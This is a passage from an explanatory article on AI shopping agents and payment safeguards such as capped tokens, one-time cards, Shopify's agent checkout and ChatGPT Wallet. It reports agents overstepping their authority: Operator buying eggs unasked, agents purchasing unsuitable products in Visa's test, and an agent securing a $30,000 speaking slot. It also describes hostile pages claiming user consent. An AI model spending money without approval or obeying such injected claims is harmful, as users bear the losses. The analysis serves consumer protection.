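The protocol has 17 other founding contributors, among them Google, IBM, the payments company Circle and the furniture retailer Wayfair. Many of the rest are blockchain organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Target and Best Buy are not on the list. The press release reprinted by Cejvan (2026) in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* quotes 15 of the contributors, though not Google or IBM. All 15 express support, but none reports using the protocol for live purchases. The launch material also focuses on businesses buying from each other, so ordinary shoppers may not benefit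 for a while.

### A holiday for under $3,000

PYMNTS gives the example of a person who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. She has approved a budget, but the agent still has to choose the airline, the fare conditions and whether to add insurance.

Suppose the hotel costs $1,500, and the agent finds a non-refundable flight for $1,100 and a fully refundable one for $1,400. Both keep the trip under $3,000, so the budget doesn't determine which to book. The agent books the cheaper one and ticks the box accepting its conditions. Two weeks later the user's father falls ill, and she cancels.

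On average, the cheaper fare is the better choice only if her chance of cancelling is below about 21% (1 − 1,100/1,400). For most travelers, the chance is probably well below that. But she may have known that her father was unwell, and the agent couldn't have known unless she told it or it asked.

She would probably struggle to get the $1,100 back. Under UETA, the airline can have a valid contract even though she never read the conditions. She told the agent to book, which gave it more authority than Fowler gave Operator, and the fare was within her limit. If the airline showed a review page, the rule on uncorrected errors is unlikely to help her. An EU customer couldn't rely on the usual 14-day right to cancel online purchases either, because it doesn't cover air tickets. Her best hope may be the airline's own cancellation policy.

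The Legal Context Protocol could prove which fare conditions the agent accepted, but that would mostly help the airline. The protocol's advisory policy might have stopped the booking if she had never used the airline before, but a price limit might not have. One sample policy, written for a business, requires human approval only above $10,000. The suggested checks don't include refundability, so the policy software would miss the condition that cost her the money unless a developer added it as a separate field.

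A confirmation before payment would have given her a chance to reconsider, provided it included more than the price. It is easy to say yes to "Book the flight for $1,100?" She needed to know that she would lose the money if she cancelled, and that paying $300 more would avoid this.

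## 2025 to November 2026: from typing a card number to approving a payment

The user booking that flight would have had her last chance to object at the payment step, which companies have redesigned several times since Operator. In January 2025, Operator gave the user control of its browser so that she could type her card number. By November 2026, a ChatGPT customer could save her card once and approve each purchase with her face or fingerprint, and the agent then paid with a substitute card number.

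Typing a card number lets the shop charge the card, and it also makes the buyer stop and decide whether she wants the order. When a shop keeps the card on file, nobody has to type the number, so the buyer loses that moment to decide. This is how Operator could buy the eggs. Newer designs are meant to restore that decision without requiring the buyer to type the number.

### Instant Checkout's capped token

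On 29 September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), users bought one item at a time, tapping "Buy" and then confirming the order, shipping and payment details. ChatGPT then sent the order to the seller's system through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. The model didn't click through a website, so it couldn't place an order by accident by clicking a button marked "continue".

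Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, after the buyer checked out, OpenAI sent her card details to the merchant's payment provider with an "allowance" that listed what the card could pay for. The provider returned a token that worked only within that allowance. OpenAI forwarded the token to the merchant, who used it to collect the money.

Every allowance has to include:

- a maximum amount and its currency
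- the merchant
- the checkout session, meaning this particular order
- an expiry time
- a reason, for which the only permitted value is "one_time"

Suppose a user buys a $32 candle, and the token allows $32 for that seller until six o'clock. Even if a hostile message fooled the model completely, the payment provider should still refuse a charge of $320, a second charge of $32 or a charge from another shop. The provider checks each charge against the token's limits without reading the conversation, so nothing the model writes afterwards can raise them. An attacker would need a bug or a break-in at one of the companies involved to get past these limits.

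However, the cap's protection depends on the amount OpenAI sets, and in the example in OpenAI's specification, that amount is the checkout total. A $32 cap set this way would not stop the purchase of the wrong candle at the same price. A cap of $19.68, the total Operator reported for the eggs, would have blocked the $31.43 charge, but a cap copied from the checkout would have allowed it. The user therefore has to catch anything that went wrong before the approval, because the token only protects against what happens afterward.

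### Why OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout lasted about five months. OpenAI quietly removed it on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. On 24 March OpenAI said the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" it wanted, as quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. Merchants could use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would focus on helping people find products.

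Others gave less flattering reasons. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that Instant Checkout was prone to errors and that merchants found its 4% fee too high. OpenAI had announced that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". But on 3 March, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

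TechInformed also found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, so the company had dropped it as a mass-market feature but kept the technology. The token is not blamed in any of these accounts. It seems to have worked as a limit, but it helped only at shops that had agreed to connect their systems and pay the fee.

OpenAI was now sending shoppers back to retailers' own websites, where an agent uses an ordinary checkout page and each shop decides which checks to run. A payment token used there has to look like a normal card number. In June 2026 Visa announced that it would connect its network to ChatGPT, potentially for purchases at any merchant that accepts Visa. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals.

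### Muse's one-time card

Meta's agent Muse was available to consumers before OpenAI had a new wallet. Since September 2026, Muse has paid through Link, Stripe's wallet, using a one-time card that hides the user's real card.

According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the agent sends a spending request, and Link notifies the user, who reviews the request on Link's website or in its app. Link gives the agent a one-time card or payment token only if the user approves.

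This sequence matters because an agent that depends on Link can't pay without asking first. The limit now holds even if the model doesn't recognise the order button, because the shop requires a card number and only Link can supply one. The user also approves the payment in Link, outside the chat, so a misled model can't falsely report that the user has already agreed. The limit doesn't apply at a shop that already has the user's card on file.

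A one-time card also limits the damage from a leak, because a fake shop that copies the number can't use it for a second purchase. The single charge the card allows can still be large, though.

Approving a payment doesn't guarantee that the user will receive what she ordered. etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026) retells a case from CNBC in which Maia Bittner, head of product at the financial technology company Imprint, asked Muse to buy windscreen wipers from the car parts retailer AutoZone. About 17 hours later, Muse told her that AutoZone had cancelled the order because of an unspecified error, and suggested that she order the wipers from Amazon herself. The failure was relatively safe, but it delayed her purchase.

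### What Shopify enforces and what it only asks for

Shopify, whose software runs the checkout pages of many online shops, opened those pages to browser agents on 28 September 2026. The agent gets four tools, one each to read the checkout, update it, place the order and return to the shop. The tools work on the same checkout page the buyer has open in her browser.

Search Engine Journal describes the rules in enough detail to separate those in Shopify's code from those in its documentation for developers.

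| The checkout's code enforces | The documentation asks of the agent |
|---|---|
| The agent can't change the items in the order | Show the buyer the current order and total |
| The agent can't enter a new card, only choose a saved one or use an existing approval from Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet | Get the buyer's permission to place the order |
| Shop Pay logins and 3D Secure checks return control to the buyer | Don't treat a Shop Pay approval or a "ready" status as that permission |

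In a 3D Secure check, the bank that issued the card asks the cardholder to confirm the payment, for example in a banking app. The agent can't skip this step because the bank is waiting for the cardholder's answer. But banks don't ask for confirmation of every payment, and the shop and the user may not know in advance whether the bank will ask.

The most important rule is in the right-hand column. Nothing in Search Engine Journal's description suggests that the tool for placing an order checks whether the buyer agreed to it. If she has a card saved in Shop Pay and her bank doesn't ask for verification, an agent that doesn't ask her first could buy the contents of her basket, repeating the egg purchase on a checkout designed for agents. The rule about items prevents a last-minute swap, but not a mistake the agent made while filling the basket.

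Agents should also sign their requests with Web Bot Auth, because unsigned ones risk delays or blocking.

The tools do make agents more dependable in other ways. In Shopify's own test on ten checkout tasks, an agent using them succeeded in all 60 attempts, while one that read and clicked through the page succeeded in 56. The difference of four could be chance, and the test used only two of Shopify's test shops and one model. The tools made a bigger difference to speed, cutting the time per attempt from 27.4 seconds to 10.3. That gives a user watching the screen little time to step in, so the user relies even more on the agent to ask the question it is supposed to ask.

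### ChatGPT Wallet, step by step

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. It built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa for dots, its always-on agents, and offered it first to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible American cards. A purchase goes like this:

1. The user saves a card once. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* notes that she enters it in a secure form, never in the chat, and that her bank may want to verify her.
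2. Her dot finds the product and prepares the checkout.
3. She sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card she has selected.
4. She approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
5. The payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
6. The dot pays with the token at the shop's ordinary checkout, and the charge lands on her real card.

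The merchant may still decline an order after the user approves the payment. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) points out that fraud systems built to catch automated checkouts may flag legitimate purchases. OpenAI tells users to look for the merchant's confirmation, because approving the payment doesn't by itself confirm the order.

OpenAI calls this the first wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's real card details, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). That claim seems to conflict with Muse, which had already been paying with Link's one-time cards for two months. The main strength of both designs is that the network creates the token after the approval, so a dot that never asks for approval has no token to spend.

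For purchases that go through the Wallet, this solves the problem of agents paying without asking, which OpenAI tried for almost two years to train away. In OpenAI's recall test, GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions. With the Wallet, the other 2% should stop at checkout with the card field empty. A hostile page can't get round this by telling the agent that the user has already agreed, because the agent can't supply the user's fingerprint. The shop doesn't get the real card number either, so a later data breach there can't expose it.

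What the token limits is less clear. Instant Checkout's allowance fixed the amount and the merchant, but in its release note for the Wallet, OpenAI promises only "a substitute payment credential", though Business Today calls the token single-use. Unless the network refuses any charge above the approved total, a dishonest shop could show the user $40 and take $400, and she would have to notice the difference on her statement and dispute it.

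### What a fingerprint can't catch

Every part of the system can work and the user can still end up with the wrong item. For example, the dot might choose the wrong size of printer cartridge, and the user might approve it with her fingerprint while getting off a bus.

Even a careful user can check only what the screen shows. The merchant, items, total and card would be enough for her to catch the wrong cartridge if she remembers her printer model, but not to catch that the holiday flight is non-refundable. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the total on the approval screen comes from the shop's system or from the dot's reading of the page. The dot could misread the page, as Operator did with the eggs.

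Approving a payment also doesn't reliably protect the user from fake shops. She may see the item she asked for at an attractive price, from a merchant whose name sounds right, and approve the purchase. The token keeps the scammer from getting her card number, which is an improvement on Comet filling in a saved card at Guardio's fake Walmart. But the scammer still gets her payment, and she has to try to recover it.

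The Wallet also doesn't cover orders charged to a card that the shop has on file. To get the stronger limit everywhere, a user would have to delete her saved cards from the shops her agent visits. Few people are likely to do this, because OpenAI doesn't suggest it in its release note and it would slow down their own shopping.

### Approving purchases in advance

The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases entirely at some point. They would set a spending limit, a category of goods or a time period, and purchases within those rules would go through without individual approval. Business Today lists spending limits among the features at launch, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* says the first rollout doesn't include them, which fits OpenAI's own account.

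Stripe has similar plans for Link. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, told Ortutay and Sweet that he expects people to approve most purchases at first. He then imagined the agent asking, after a thousand approvals, "Do you want me to just not check?"

Visa earns money when people pay by card, so Forestell has a commercial interest in that idea. But he has a point, because the research on approval fatigue suggests that a user's thousandth approval may be worth very little, while a payment network can apply the same cap to every purchase. For a weekly order of cat food, a firm limit of $40 at one shop might protect the user better than a prompt she has stopped reading.

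But a cap limits the loss without detecting the mistake. If a user lets her agent spend up to $150 a week on groceries, it could buy the $31 eggs without asking her. If it misunderstood something basic about what she wants, it could waste up to $7,800 in a year without exceeding the cap, though she would presumably notice the wrong groceries sooner.

The rules also differ in how firmly anyone can enforce them. A network can check an amount, date or merchant against a stored value. A category is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether a $90 coffee machine from a supermarket counts as groceries. If a model makes that decision, the limit again depends on a model's judgment.

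Payment systems elsewhere have been slower to stop requiring approval for each payment. Business Standard reports that the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's UPI payment system, paused a scheme to let agents make small payments without separate approvals while it worked on user protection and liability. In a Visa pilot in Poland, an agent shopped at real online stores, but the buyer had to authorise every transaction. Rzeczpospolita's *AI zrobi zakupy za Polaków?* explains that Visa designed the process, which used biometrics, to meet European customer authentication rules. In a survey that Visa cited alongside the pilot, 62% of respondents feared that an agent might buy something without their consent.

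### How often agents choose badly

Whether individual approvals are worth keeping depends on how many mistakes they would have to catch. Visa's shopping test gives some idea. Visa had 22 models from 12 developers attempt each of 15 tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop, three times. The models failed 42.8% of the 990 runs. Visa reports that the best model passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst 28.9%.

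The tasks were realistically difficult. A simulated customer says that she wants a television and that a relative recommended a brand, but she doesn't mention her budget or the video formats she needs. The model has to ask about these, and if no product fits, it should buy nothing.

In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model bought something anyway. Visa's figure includes purchases of the wrong product and purchases where the model hadn't asked enough questions to justify its choice, so some customers in the second group may have ended up with a suitable television by luck. News reports have described both kinds as purchases of the wrong product. The other failures ended without a purchase and would only have wasted a real customer's time.

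The models passed all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time, compared with the roughly 19% expected if every attempt had the same 57.2% probability of success. Visa stresses that the models were inconsistent, but they were more consistent than chance, so some must be reliable at some tasks and poor at others. This is better for a customer who knows which tasks her model does reliably, though she usually won't know.

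The benchmark doesn't cover checkout or payment yet, and Visa sells services that it presents as a remedy for the lack of trust in shopping agents. A summary from Visa's Taiwanese branch gives slightly different results, with 56.6% of runs passing, and doesn't explain the change. However, *EComAgentBench* (2026), an independent study, found the same weakness. Models failed on 12% to 31% of the requirements that users stated in their request, 27% to 57% of those they had to find in the user's profile, and 29% to 55% of those they had to ask about. Models that chose a product early almost always finished the task, but they were no better at meeting the hidden requirements.

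These errors are hard to catch on an approval screen. A user who asked for a television will notice if the agent picked a laptop, but she is much less likely to notice that the television lacks a video format she never mentioned, because the screen shows what the agent chose and not what it failed to ask.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw an action's exact details, much as the Wallet shows them, approved 43% of unsafe actions. If an agent proposed a badly chosen purchase in 23% of attempts and users approved 43% of those, about one attempt in ten would end in a purchase the user shouldn't have made. With the most informative request, which also stated the combined effect, it would be about one in 18. These are rough estimates rather than forecasts, because the volunteers weren't buying televisions. Still, what an approval screen shows could matter about as much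 as whether there is one.

### The $30,000 speaking slot

The most expensive mistake recorded here happened outside a checkout. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up, asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent found one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which retells a New York Times story.

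Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt gives the AI conflicting instructions. He said Tasklet doesn't recommend agents for shopping yet, and that he isn't comfortable with it himself.

CBS News doesn't report whether Heyneman paid or was obliged to. An approval screen showing $30,000, or any sensible cap, would almost certainly have stopped a payment. But an agent that arranges things by email can accept an offer days before anyone asks for money, so the user may already have a commitment to get out of when the payment request appears. Only a confirmation before the agent accepts the offer would prevent that.

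### Who pays for the agent's mistake

If a bad purchase gets through, the customer can try to return the goods. The card companies don't agree on who bears the loss if that fails.

American Express takes the most generous position. It told CBS News that its new service "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error". The service covers purchases made through specified agents, whose identity American Express verifies at purchase. ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to connect to the company's system for agent purchases, so its users may be among the first to find out how well the protection works. Stripe also offers some protection, according to Realtid.

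Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, described the opposite view to Kiplinger: "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." Kiplinger compares using an agent to lending someone your credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, your bank will consider the purchase authorised because you handed over the card. JPMorgan's terms for agents and several retailers' terms are based on much the same idea.

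The comparison to lending someone a card works well when the agent has open-ended permission. It works less well when the customer approved one particular order, such as a blue kettle for $45 from a named shop, because then there is a record of exactly what she allowed.

Visa is somewhere in between. Forestell said Visa will judge disputes by its usual questions of whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a third possibility, in which both did everything right but "something happened in the middle", where the agent is. Visa's answer is to collect more data about each purchase to prevent such cases, which doesn't commit it to paying when they occur.

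The Wallet creates a record of the approval for every purchase, and that record may decide many disputes. It supports the user if she approved a 55-inch television and the dot ordered a 65-inch one, but it supports the shop if the dot proposed the wrong television and she approved it without looking. It isn't clear from American Express's statement whether the company would still treat the second case as the agent's error. OpenAI writes that customers keep their card's protections for qualifying disputes, but in its example, a defective item, the shop is at fault.

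There may also be no neutral record of what the agent saw before it made its proposal. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well merchants' websites work for agents, observes that the only record of the terms displayed at the time of the decision is the agent's own. To prove that the shop's page listed the wrong screen size, the user has to get that record from the company whose agent may have misread the page.

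American Express can afford generous cover for now. Agents account for only 0.4% of the world's online shopping transactions, according to Bain & Company figures cited by Realtid, so even frequent errors would cost a card company little. The cover will be harder to sustain if agents take on a large share of purchases, and harder still once customers stop approving each one. With a spending rule in place, the user approved only a limit of $800 and never saw the television.
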